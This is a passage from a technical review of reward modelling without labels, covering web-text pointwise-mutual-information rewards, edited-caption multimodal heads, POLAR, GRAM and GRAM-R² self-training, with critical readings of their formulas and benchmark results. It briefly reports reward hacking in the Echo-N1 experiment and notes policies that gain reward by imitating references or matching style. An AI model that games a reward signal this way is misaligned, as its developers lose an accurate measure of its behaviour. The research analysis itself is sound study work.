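The training task contains no notion of a good answer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out what this kind of comparison does teach. Let P(y | x) be the probability that continuation y follows beginning x, and P(y) how common y is overall. For two continuations a and b, training prefers a to b at a rate proportional to P(a | x)P(b), and b to a at a rate proportional to P(b | x)P(a). The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the ratio between these rates. Leaving the centring term aside, the ideal score is therefore

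s(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] + a constant for each x

This measures how much likelier a continuation is after this beginning than after a random one. Statisticians call it pointwise mutual information.

Quality can cancel out of the formula. Suppose geometry makes up half of the text that follows a geometry problem but a tenth of all text, and 90% of text is correct whatever its subject. A correct geometry continuation is then (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 5 times as common after a geometry problem as in text overall. An incorrect one is also (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5 times as common. Both score log 5, so the model has learned about topics but not correctness.

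The cancellation requires that the share of correct text not depend on the beginning, but in mathematics it often does. One FineMath page asks for the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose diagonal is 56 feet. The correct answer, 16 feet, is far more likely to appear after that question than after others, while a wrong answer such as 18 feet is not. When a question has a specific answer, whether a response is correct depends partly on whether it fits the question, which would explain why the largest gains were in mathematics.

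The same page shows that the training signal is imprecise. After the answer, it lists similar exercises about boxes and rooms, so depending on where the text is cut, the "preferred response" may be more exercises instead of a solution. A continuation can also run into an unrelated page because the team joined pages into a stream.

This method cannot learn to reward honesty, courtesy or brevity, because these qualities suit almost any prompt and anything equally common after every prompt cancels out. It also gives a high score to a popular misconception that often follows a particular question. Web pages rarely contain refusals to answer dangerous questions, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn when to refuse.

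The gains in safety are therefore somewhat puzzling. They may reflect the low starting point, since a random head has no reliable connection to what a prompt means, and any training that creates one could lift it above chance. They may also arise because people evidently prefer answers that fit the prompt, although many bad answers fit too. When Fan and colleagues scored a sample of their data with the larger Skywork model, which was trained on preferences, true continuations also scored higher than mismatched ones, by about 4 points on average.

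### An extension to images

Li and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the web-text paper, applied the idea to pictures and captions. Their results test the theory but, given the shared authorship, are not an independent replication. They trained a model using captions of other images as the rejected responses, and it learned to pick the right caption 99% of the time in training. Matching alone did not help on Multimodal RewardBench, where the model scored 55.9%, slightly below the 56.3% of an untrained model that judged responses by their likelihood.

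To fix this, Li and colleagues edited the true caption, for instance by turning a red fence blue. Topic, author and length stay the same, so the model has to detect the changed fact. In a simplified case where a share η of the original captions is correct, the ideal score gap between a correct version and an incorrect one is log(η/(1 − η)), or about 2.2 when η is 90%. They trained only a head, mostly on edited captions, and left the underlying 32-billion-parameter model unchanged. The resulting reward model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, another test of judgements about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. At one point they did use preference labels, from a benchmark, to choose which of the model's internal layers the head should read.

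The heads ranked a caption above a copy with a planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not identify the most accurate of 16 genuine captions from one policy. The captions they chose mentioned absent objects about as often as the policy's default caption did.

Li and colleagues then trained a head on the policy's own outputs, which automatic checkers had labelled right or wrong. Using this head to select captions cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the default captions. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, against 66.9% for a head of the same size trained on edited captions. For captions, the same kind of checker labelled the training data and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other errors.

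In another of their experiments, a head that learned to prefer human captions to the policy's own scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and selected captions that mentioned more absent objects than random choice did. It had learned to recognise human writing, which can happen when the two sides of a comparison have different authors. Web-text training avoids this problem because both the preferred and the rejected continuations come from web pages. But its reward models are not trained on language models' mistakes, which they later have to judge.

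## POLAR and telling one policy from another

Dou and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University developed POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), which first trains a reward model without labels on language models' own responses, which web-text training leaves out. The reward model is given one response and learns to tell which of two others came from the same language model. After some fine-tuning on human rankings, it scores a policy's responses by how well they match a good response to the same prompt.

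### From an optimal policy to a reward

The idea comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the initial policy writes response y, and π*(y) the probability under the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. That policy has an exact form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that for any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. It is therefore highest when π is π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

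r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Suppose β is 1 and a response has probability 0.2 under the initial policy and 0.6 under the optimal one. Its reward is log 3, or 1.10, plus the constant. A second response, whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, has a reward of −0.51 plus the same constant, so the first response's reward is higher by 1.61 whatever the constant is. A developer who knew both policies could calculate every reward without defining what makes a response good.

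In practice a developer has no such probabilities for the policy they want, only examples of what it might write, so from here the argument is an analogy rather than a derivation. The trained model is given a prompt and two responses, one from each policy, and a single response reveals very little about the probabilities behind it. POLAR's score also differs from the log ratio in the formula. Averaged over the optimal policy's responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two policies, which grows as they move apart, while POLAR's score should rise as they get closer. Dou and colleagues describe the switch as motivated by the formula. The formula is a good reason to compare policies, but it doesn't prove that POLAR's score is the right reward.

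### Learning which model wrote what

For each training example, the team takes the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long, and picks two language models at random. One model writes two continuations and the other writes one. The first model's two continuations serve as the reference and the matching candidate, and the reward model has to score the matching candidate above the other model's:

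loss = −log σ(s(reference, same model) − s(reference, other model))

Here s is the score and σ is the logistic function, so this is the Bradley–Terry loss with "same author" in place of "better". Nobody has to label the texts, because the pipeline already records which model wrote each one.

The pool contains 184 models: 53 open base models (which have only learned to predict text), 53 chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one base model, InternLM3-8B. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter POLAR model, these models generated 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 11 million in the web-text set. About 99% came from base models continuing documents, although the finished reward model mostly judges chat responses. Pre-training took 912 GPUs 175 hours. Generating the text cost extra, and Dou and colleagues expect data for this method to cost considerably more than data for an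 ordinary language model.

The analysis that Li and colleagues applied to matched text also works here. With a large pool, and a reference that reveals its author, the loss is smallest when the score is roughly

log [P(candidate | the reference's author) / P(candidate | another model)] + a constant

Suppose the pool's models answer a question correctly 45% of the time on average, and that all correct answers count as one candidate and all wrong answers as another. If the reference comes from a model that is right 90% of the time, a correct candidate scores log(0.9/0.45) = 0.69 and a wrong one scores log(0.1/0.55) = −1.70. If it comes from a model that is right only 20% of the time, the correct candidate scores −0.81 and the wrong one scores 0.37. The pre-trained model would then reward mistakes, because any standard of quality has to come from the choice of reference.

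### Adding human preferences

Company staff then ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Training on these rankings took about half an hour on 16 GPUs.

Dou and colleagues describe the source of the three responses in two ways. In their account of the method, a single model writes all three, so style would vary little and the reward model would learn mostly about quality from the rankings. According to their appendix, most prompts came from public preference sets that already had two responses, and the team added a third from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. When the responses have different authors, a reward model can still predict some of the rankings from style.

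POLAR used 150,000 labelled examples, more than the Skywork reward model it was compared with in experiments. The team presents 150,000 as a large saving and lists 40 million for Skywork, but the experiments used the first-generation Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 pairs according to the same appendix. POLAR used far less labelled data than the InternLM2 reward models in the same tests, which learned from over 2.4 million preference samples (some annotated by people, some generated by AI). It also used less than WorldPM, whose 15 million forum pairs needed no paid annotators.

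### Preference tests with the best answer in view

Most of the preference tests use questions from RMB, each with several ranked responses. POLAR receives the top-ranked response as its reference and has to choose between the second and third. Adding the top-ranked response to the conventional reward models' prompts lowered their average accuracy.

According to the published summary, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model scored 81.0% on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. These percentages could come from as few as 84 questions in the first category and 76 in the second, but the gaps are too large to be chance. The next table, which gives accuracies in per cent, helps to explain the gaps. It includes an embedding model from OpenAI, which converts each text to a list of numbers and scores a candidate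 by its similarity to the reference.

| Category | Skywork 27B, no reference | Embedding similarity | POLAR 1.8B, pre-training only | POLAR 1.8B, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 54.8 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 79.8 |
| Creative writing | 56.6 | 78.1 | 64.5 | 85.5 |
| Question answering | 62.0 | 57.1 | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 47.1 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Harmlessness | 75.9 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 74.2 |
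| All questions | 72.4 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 74.0 |

The embedding model has no training in human preferences, yet it beats the Skywork model by 18 points on science and technology and by over 21 on creative writing. Having the best answer to compare with accounts for much of POLAR's lead in these two categories, but not for its results in coding or question answering, where the embedding model does worse than Skywork and POLAR does better. Across all questions, the small POLAR model leads Skywork by only 1.6 points and the larger one, at 76.3%, by 3.9.

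Label-free pre-training alone gives 66.3%, about the same as embedding similarity. It produces a model that can compare responses, and the model then learns which differences matter from people's rankings.

### Training policies

Dou and colleagues next trained four policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference written by GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks covering chat, instruction following, code, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

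| Policy | Before training | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 1.8B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 58.34 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.44 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 57.84 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 66.64 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR gave the best average for every policy, and even its 1.8-billion-parameter model beat WorldPM, which is 40 times as large. The advantage therefore persisted after optimisation, but the paper, like WorldPM's, reports only final scores.

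The gains are uneven. Three automated chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) account for 59% of Llama's total rise. A policy that learns to write more like GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 may score higher with an AI judge without being much more useful. But Llama also improved from 29.8% to 39.9% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where style can't raise the score. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, its score fell from 60.7% to 50.7%.

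All four policies, or versions of them, were also in the reward model's pre-training pool, which included the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and 78 checkpoints of the base version of InternLM3-8B. InternLM's *POLAR* repository gives some evidence of how POLAR performs with a policy outside the pool, Qwen3-8B. Training with POLAR raised that policy's AlpacaEval score from 87.2 to 95.4 and its WildBench score from 58.4 to 72.1, but its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition only from 75.5 to 75.8. The repository gives no results for another reward model on this policy, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is due to POLAR.

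### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of pre-training and references, the team trained two simpler reward models on the same human rankings. One had no pre-training, and the other had neither pre-training nor references. The team then trained the InternLM3-8B policy, which averaged 56.49 at the start, on each model's scores.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Policy average, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 7B |
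|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete POLAR | 74.0 | 62.60 | 76.3 | 63.18 |
| Without pre-training | 72.6 | 59.45 | 76.5 | 60.76 |
| Also without references | 63.3 | 57.60 | 70.8 | 59.73 |

Without pre-training, the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model's preference accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell by 3.15, about half the gain from training. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose slightly without pre-training, while the policy's average fell by 2.42 points. Removing references as well lowered the smaller model's accuracy by a further 9.3 points, but its policy's average by only 1.85.

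A developer choosing by static accuracy would have kept the references and dropped the expensive pre-training, even though the pre-training was more valuable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily lead to better policy training.

It is unclear why pre-training improves policies so much more than test scores. Plausibly, it helps because a policy's responses change during training, and the pre-trained model has seen text from many models, good and bad. A fixed test set would hardly measure that benefit. However, the simpler reward models were also not trained on the very large amount of extra text, and the team did not run the control that Askell and colleagues used, next-word training on the same text.

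In the ablation, the 7-billion-parameter model without POLAR's pre-training, which is an ordinary language model taught to use references, brought the policy to 60.76, slightly above the 60.49 from WorldPM. Anyone with good references and 150,000 rankings could therefore get much of POLAR's lead over conventional reward models.

### The scaling law

Dou and colleagues trained five more reward models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens. The loss on held-out examples closely followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

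L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 9%, since 10^(−0.0425) is about 0.907. The formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters. A similar law for computation implies that each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 7.6%.

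The law can't hold indefinitely, because some loss will always remain. If two models both answer "Beijing" when asked for China's capital, for example, no reward model can identify which of them wrote it. Both finished POLAR models are also larger than any of the five used to fit the law.

A lower loss means that a reward model is better at telling policies apart, but not necessarily that it gives better rewards. The team reports no policies trained with the five models in the fit, so the only evidence comes from the two finished models. The larger one did better with all four policies, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, but it also had almost four times as much pre-training data.

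In the ablation, size helped even without pre-training. On the InternLM3 policy, the larger model beat the smaller one by 1.31 points without pre-training and by 0.58 points with it. The benefit of pre-training was 3.15 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger. Two sizes and one policy are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that the benefit grows in line with the scaling law.

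### Style or quality?

A model can identify an author by style without judging quality. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identified with very high accuracy which language model had written a text. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so most of the identifying information must be in the vocabulary. A reward model can take the same shortcut in POLAR's pre-training. When a model in the pool started repeating itself, the team shortened the repetition but kept enough to preserve the habit, which is an easy clue to authorship and is related to quality only by chance.

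Dou and colleagues reply that POLAR measures consistency between two policies, while similarity measures compare the surface of two texts. Their evidence is the comparison with the embedding model, which scored 65.5%, while the complete 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model scored 74.0%. This is inconclusive because only POLAR had trained on human rankings. Before that training, it scored 66.3%, less than a percentage point above the embedding model.

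The POLAR paper's worked examples are more persuasive. One prompt asks for a short, witty summary of the novel *Dune*. A near-copy of the reference that replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scores −7.71. An accurate joke in quite different words scores −6.92, so POLAR gave accuracy more weight than similar wording. But an exact copy of the reference scores 0.47, so a policy in training would gain far more reward by imitating the reference than by finding another good joke.

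InternLM's published scores for the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" show how much form can matter. The reference answer is three, followed by the word spelled out to show the count.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.05 |
| Counts correctly, answers three | −2.01 |
| Answers three without counting | −6.71 |
| Counts two, answers three | −7.11 |
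| Counts three, answers two | −7.13 |
| Answers two without counting | −10.82 |

The order is sensible, but a correct answer loses 4.7 points for leaving out the count and scores only 0.4 more than a response that contradicts itself. In another of the team's examples, the short correct sentence is the reference, and the same sentence scores 0.69. The developer's choice of reference therefore also determines how much detail the policy learns to give. This is useful if the reference has the right amount, but it does little to push the policy towards a better form.

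### References as a form of supervision

GPT-4o and other models wrote the 1.25 million references for policy training, without human annotators. The references still reflect human judgement, because these models had learned from human preferences and the team chose models it considered good. In this respect POLAR resembles distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers.

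If distillation explained everything, a developer could skip the reward model and train the policy to reproduce the references. Dou and colleagues tested this with the same prompts and references.

| Policy | Before training | Trained to reproduce references | Trained with POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

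Direct imitation raised some chat scores a lot. Qwen2.5-32B went from 37.3 to 75.5 on AlpacaEval, close to the 78.9 it reached with POLAR. But its score on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, fell from 57.4 to 45.1, while POLAR raised it slightly. Reinforcement learning works on responses the policy writes itself, so the policy can move towards the references without adopting another model's way of reasoning. The experiment shows that the references need a good grader to be of much use, but not that the grader has to be POLAR, because the team never trained a policy on plain embedding similarity.

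A reference can also help without providing any information about content. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, trained a policy on WorldPM's raw scores and, separately, on the probability that each response would beat a fixed reference. Reward hacking appeared after about 3,000 samples with raw scores and about 4,000 with the reference. If the probability came from the difference between two separate scores, as is usual with a Bradley–Terry model, the reference could not have changed the ranking of any two responses to the same prompt. The delay would then come from the reward's limited range, which reduces the gain from extreme scores.

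POLAR's main practical limit is still that it needs a reference for every prompt. This is a small problem when stronger models can write the references, but a serious one in specialist fields or when the policy is already among the best. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning can serve as well, which would reduce the number of references needed, but they have not yet tested this systematically.

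*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) avoids the problem by staying closer to the original idea of comparing distributions. It trains a classifier to distinguish expert responses from samples of the current policy. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a response is the expert's. The classifier is retrained as the policy changes, and it can score a response without a reference for that prompt. But the developer has to choose which response features the classifier uses and collect expert examples of the behaviour they want, whereas POLAR's pre-training happens once for all tasks.

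### When the reference is worse than the policy

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since used POLAR in larger projects. For its scientific model, *Intern-S1* (2025), the lab used the 7-billion-parameter version as the main source of reward on open-ended tasks, again with references from randomly chosen strong models. Training covered more than 1,000 tasks and several kinds of reward at once, so it is hard to tell from the model's results how much POLAR contributed.

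A project on peer review is more revealing, although it comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent test. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to review scientific papers. Part of the reward was POLAR's score for the model's review against a human-written one, and the rest came from rules on format, searching and citations.

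| Reviewer | Average POLAR score | Annotators preferred it to the human review |
|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer (after training) | −0.91 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B (before training) | −2.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −4.26 | 25% |

POLAR ranks the systems in the same order as the annotators, except at the top, where it puts the policy trained on its scores above GPT-5.2. On replies to reviewers, the trained policy came first on both measures. The differences near the top are slight and may come from as few as 20 comparisons per system, since every published rate is a multiple of 5%.

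The bigger difficulty is that annotators already preferred the untrained model's reviews to the human ones 80% of the time. POLAR was therefore rewarding the policy for moving closer to the human reviews, which annotators liked less. Their preference for the policy's reviews still rose by 5 points, but the citation rules may have caused that rise, and Su and colleagues did not test the rewards separately.

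*QUEST* (2026) trains AI agents to write research reports. A language model scores each report and a reference separately against the same written criteria, using the reference only to set the scale. In early tests without a reference, about half of all responses scored close to the maximum. A report with a different structure or style can still beat the reference, but a person or a model has to write the criteria.

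## GRAM and learning from unlabelled answers

POLAR needs a good answer to a prompt before it can score any other. GRAM, published the same year by a team mainly at Northeastern University in Shenyang, also learns from unlabelled answers, but it can compare any two responses, good or bad. Its second stage still needs preference labels, so the main question is how much training on unlabelled answers adds.

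### The same pairs, two kinds of reward model

Wang and colleagues based GRAM's design on a preliminary comparison of discriminative and generative reward models. They trained both kinds on the same 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for models trained on 400,000 pairs, starting from Llama models of two sizes. It also includes GRAM, which adds a training stage on unlabelled answers and a modified loss to the generative model.

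| Reward model | Held-out pairs, 3B | RewardBench, 3B | Held-out pairs, 8B | RewardBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Discriminative, also trained to predict text | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 85.1 |

The plain discriminative models were 2.5 to 3 points ahead on held-out pairs from the training source and about 6 points behind on RewardBench. The RewardBench gap is too large to be chance. The gap on held-out pairs is less certain because a test of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 3 points. It does, however, have the same direction at both model sizes.

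Wang and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry loss is such a strong signal that a capable language model overfits when it maps each response straight to a score. A generative model has a harder task because it must process an instruction and two responses in one sequence, and they argue that the variety in this input pushes it towards more general rules. They did not test this explanation directly. The generative model also keeps the language model's original output layer and processes both responses before choosing between them, and either difference could help it on unfamiliar data.

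The second row of the table is mixed evidence for overfitting. Adding text prediction to the training of the 8-billion-parameter discriminative model closed more than half the RewardBench gap, as one would expect if overfitting were the problem. Adding it at 3 billion parameters made both results worse.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a related result for value models, the networks used in reinforcement learning to predict how well an unfinished response will turn out. The generative value model had a modest advantage over the discriminative one on familiar mathematics problems, but on harder competition problems its squared error was less than half as large.

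### Two responses without a label

In GRAM's first stage, the language model learns to write two responses to a prompt, one after the other. For a prompt x and responses a and b, the loss is

−log P(a | x) − log P(b | x, a)

This is ordinary next-word training, and nobody has to say which response is better. The first term teaches the model what answers to the prompt look like. The second teaches it how another answer might relate to one it has already read. Wang and colleagues expect this to help the model compare answers later.

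In the second stage, the model reads the prompt and both responses and learns to predict the letter of the preferred one. To score a response, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the scored response is better, which reduces any bias towards the first or second position. During policy training, the policy generates the reference itself by choosing the most probable word at each step, so GRAM doesn't need a stronger model to write references.

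### Label smoothing as a limit on confidence

The second stage also uses label smoothing, which tells the model to be slightly unsure of every label. Let d be the gap between the model's internal scores for the letters A and B. Considering only those two letters, the probability of A is σ(d). For a pair labelled A, smoothing gives a weight of 1 − ε to A and ε to B:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

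Since σ(−d) = e^(−d) σ(d), the last logarithm equals log σ(d) − d. Substituting this gives

loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the second is a charge for confidence. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1 + ε, which is zero when σ(d) = 1 − ε, or

d = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

GRAM uses ε = 0.1, so the ideal gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives the labelled answer a probability of 90%. Widening the gap to 5 would raise the loss from 0.33 to 0.51, so smoothing limits overconfidence, as centring did for the web-text reward models. On average, smoothing has the same effect as assuming that one label in ten is wrong at random.

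Wang and colleagues present the formula as a link between generative and discriminative training, but the link is only partial. A discriminative model scores each response separately, so its rankings are always consistent. GRAM computes d from two responses together, so it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The best ε depends on the test. Held-out accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 71.9% with ε = 0.01, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. More smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data but improved transfer. But the team chose ε after seeing the RewardBench results, so the published score is slightly inflated.

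### What the unlabelled stage adds

The experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model separate the two techniques. Entries are accuracies on RewardBench.

| | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled stage only | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Unlabelled stage first | 82.1 | 83.6 |

The unlabelled stage adds about 3.3 points and smoothing about 1.5, and each gain is largely independent of the other. At 8 billion parameters, removing the unlabelled stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. Training on only the first response of each pair lowered it by 1.9, so ordinary training on single answers would provide about half of the benefit. The other half may come from learning how two answers relate, or from training on twice as much text.

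The "unlabelled" pairs were Unified-Feedback pairs with their labels removed, not additional data, so the main experiment measures the value of training on the same kind of pairs in a second way. Accuracy generally rose as the team used more of these pairs, with the largest gain from the first 200,000. The team concludes that larger unlabelled sets could produce better reward models, but it did not test answers collected independently of any preference set, which a developer short of labels would have.

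A smaller experiment on summaries gives a better idea of how many labels are saved by training on unlabelled pairs first. All but one of the models trained on 100,000 of these, and then every model learned from 5,000 labelled pairs.

| Unlabelled pairs used first | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries filtered out | 67.4 |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6 |
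| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Unlabelled answers raised the score by 11 points even when they were unrelated, and by 18 points when they were relevant. In a separate test, the complete GRAM model reached 75.6% after training on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, compared with 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. This comparison understates how many labels GRAM needed, because it had already trained on general preference labels from Unified-Feedback, which include comparisons of summaries.

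GRAM's lead on RewardBench also didn't carry over to every benchmark. According to the later GRAM-R² paper, versions built on Qwen3 scored 68.3% and 69.9% overall on RM-Bench, but 54% to 55% on its mathematics questions, barely above chance.

### Writing reasons for existing labels

GRAM learns which answer people prefer but not why. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to write a justification before its verdict. Few preference datasets include justifications, so the team used about 40,500 pairs with written human feedback from HelpSteer3 to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model on the easier task of writing a reason for the correct label, given that label and the two responses.

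This "preference-proving model" then wrote reasons for 1 million labelled pairs from public datasets, and GRAM-R² learned to produce both the reasons and the verdicts. The human examples seem to have helped. In a trial with 100,000 pairs, training on reasons from the preference-proving model gave a score of 74.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for reasons from GPT-4o, which received only instructions.

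For each pair, the proving model writes four candidate reasons, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score:

score = −log P(reason | pair, label) / log P(reason)

The score is negative, and values nearer zero are better. Suppose a specific reason has a log-probability of −60 given the pair and −100 without it, for a score of −0.6. A stock phrase about being "clear and helpful" might have −40 and −45, for a score of −0.89. The specific reason scores better, even though the model was less likely to write it, because the pair raises its probability more.

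The paper's Bayesian argument for this rule contains an error. The stated goal is to find the most probable reason given the pair and label, but the paper's substitutions would then add log P(reason) instead of subtracting it, which would favour stock phrases. The team subtracts it, which picks the reason that best predicts the pair and label. This is a sensible aim, and the final score uses a ratio variant that depends less on length.

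The proving model always generates a justification for the label it receives, so a wrong label gets a persuasive justification whose reasons can be specific but false. Any protection against wrong labels has to come from elsewhere in the pipeline.

### Three rounds of pseudo-labels

GRAM-R² next trains on its own verdicts. In each of three rounds, it judges 750,000 unlabelled pairs from StackExchange data several times each, and the majority verdict becomes the pseudo-label. The pipeline discards malformed or very long outputs and keeps the 500,000 pairs with the most confident verdicts. The proving model writes reasons for these verdicts, and the reward model trains again on everything collected so far. After the last round, the reward model trains once more on the human reasons in HelpSteer3.

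Keeping 500,000 pairs worked better than keeping 300,000, which left out useful data, or 700,000, which included too many doubtful labels. But confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. If the model confidently makes the same mistake each time, the wrong label passes the filter and repeated judging doesn't catch it. The paper doesn't report how many pseudo-labels were right.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied self-training to reward models before Wang and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so. It used a simpler loop that kept pseudo-labels when the model was at least 80% confident. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench after each round, and the last column shows the accuracy from training on true labels for the whole dataset.

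| Model | True labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma, 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |

With a sixteenth of the labels, the Llama model recovered 88% of the benefit of having them all. As in GRAM, the unlabelled pairs were labelled ones with the labels removed, so they matched the labelled data unusually well.

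Self-training did not correct the smaller model's poor performance on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. It scored 36.0% before the three rounds and 35.7% after them, well below chance. He and colleagues attribute this to length, since longer answers tend to be right in the ordinary chat questions and wrong in the difficult ones. Training on true labels for the whole dataset raised the score only to 37.5%, so the length bias was probably in the data from the start, and the model's own verdicts could not have revealed it.

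*PerSPL* (2026) is a more recent method that learns the preferences of individual users. To guard against errors building up, it restarts the reward model from random weights before each round and adjusts its confidence estimates using only labelled comparisons.

### How much came from unlabelled data

The 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative model and 76.0% for a discriminative one trained on the same million labelled pairs. The paper's summary gives gains of 6.9 and 10.1 points, which match the 86.1% that GRAM-R² scores with 16 votes on each pair. GRAM-R² also had the HelpSteer3 reasons, which the other two models lacked.

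GRAM-R² outscored the generative model by 8.7 points in mathematics, 8.1 in code and 7.6 in safety, but by only 1.2 in chat. Learned reward models are most needed in chat, but the chat portion is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

On JudgeBench, GRAM-R² averaged 81.0%, 4.1 points above the generative model. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.4% to 83.7%. The scores on knowledge questions look suspicious, because even the plain discriminative model scored 88.2%, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.1%. The million labelled training pairs may contain similar questions. This would affect all the models trained on them, so it matters less when comparing those models with each other than when comparing them with other models.

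To separate the ingredients, the team removed them in turn. These are RM-Bench accuracies for 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only, no reasons | 79.2 |
| Labelled and unlabelled pairs, no reasons | 80.4 |
| Unlabelled pairs with reasons, without the million labelled pairs | 82.6 |
| Both, but GRAM-R² writes its own reasons for unlabelled pairs | 84.1 |
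| Complete GRAM-R² | 85.7 |

Pseudo-labels without reasons added at most 1.2 points. Adding reasons to the same pairs gave another 5.3, so most of the improvement came from learning to justify verdicts. Unlabelled pairs were only part of the training data for that.

The most direct way to measure the effect of the unlabelled pairs would be a comparison with a version that had reasons but no unlabelled pairs. The team trained one, and says that comparing it with the version that had no labelled pairs shows the value of the labels. It must therefore have scored above that version's 82.6%, so the unlabelled data added less than 3.1 points of the total 6.5-point gain. A reasonable estimate is that the 1.5 million unlabelled pairs added between one and three points.

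The scaling results fit this estimate. The team added training data in steps, starting with the million labelled pairs. Accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million examples, which include those pairs and the first round of self-training, so the second and third rounds contributed less.

The score of 82.6% without the million labelled pairs is still impressive, because it beats a model trained on all of them but without reasons. But the paper doesn't say which model produced the pseudo-labels for this version. If they came from the main run, the million labels influenced them indirectly. The 3-billion-parameter GRAM-R², which scored 83.8%, certainly benefited indirectly from the million labels, because it trained on data the 8-billion-parameter model had labelled.

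After training on 1,000 labelled science questions, GRAM-R² scored 17.1 points higher than a model trained on those questions alone. This suggests that it adapts quickly, but the task was not really new, because both the questions and the test came from HelpSteer3, the source of its human reasons.

### Training policies on the scores

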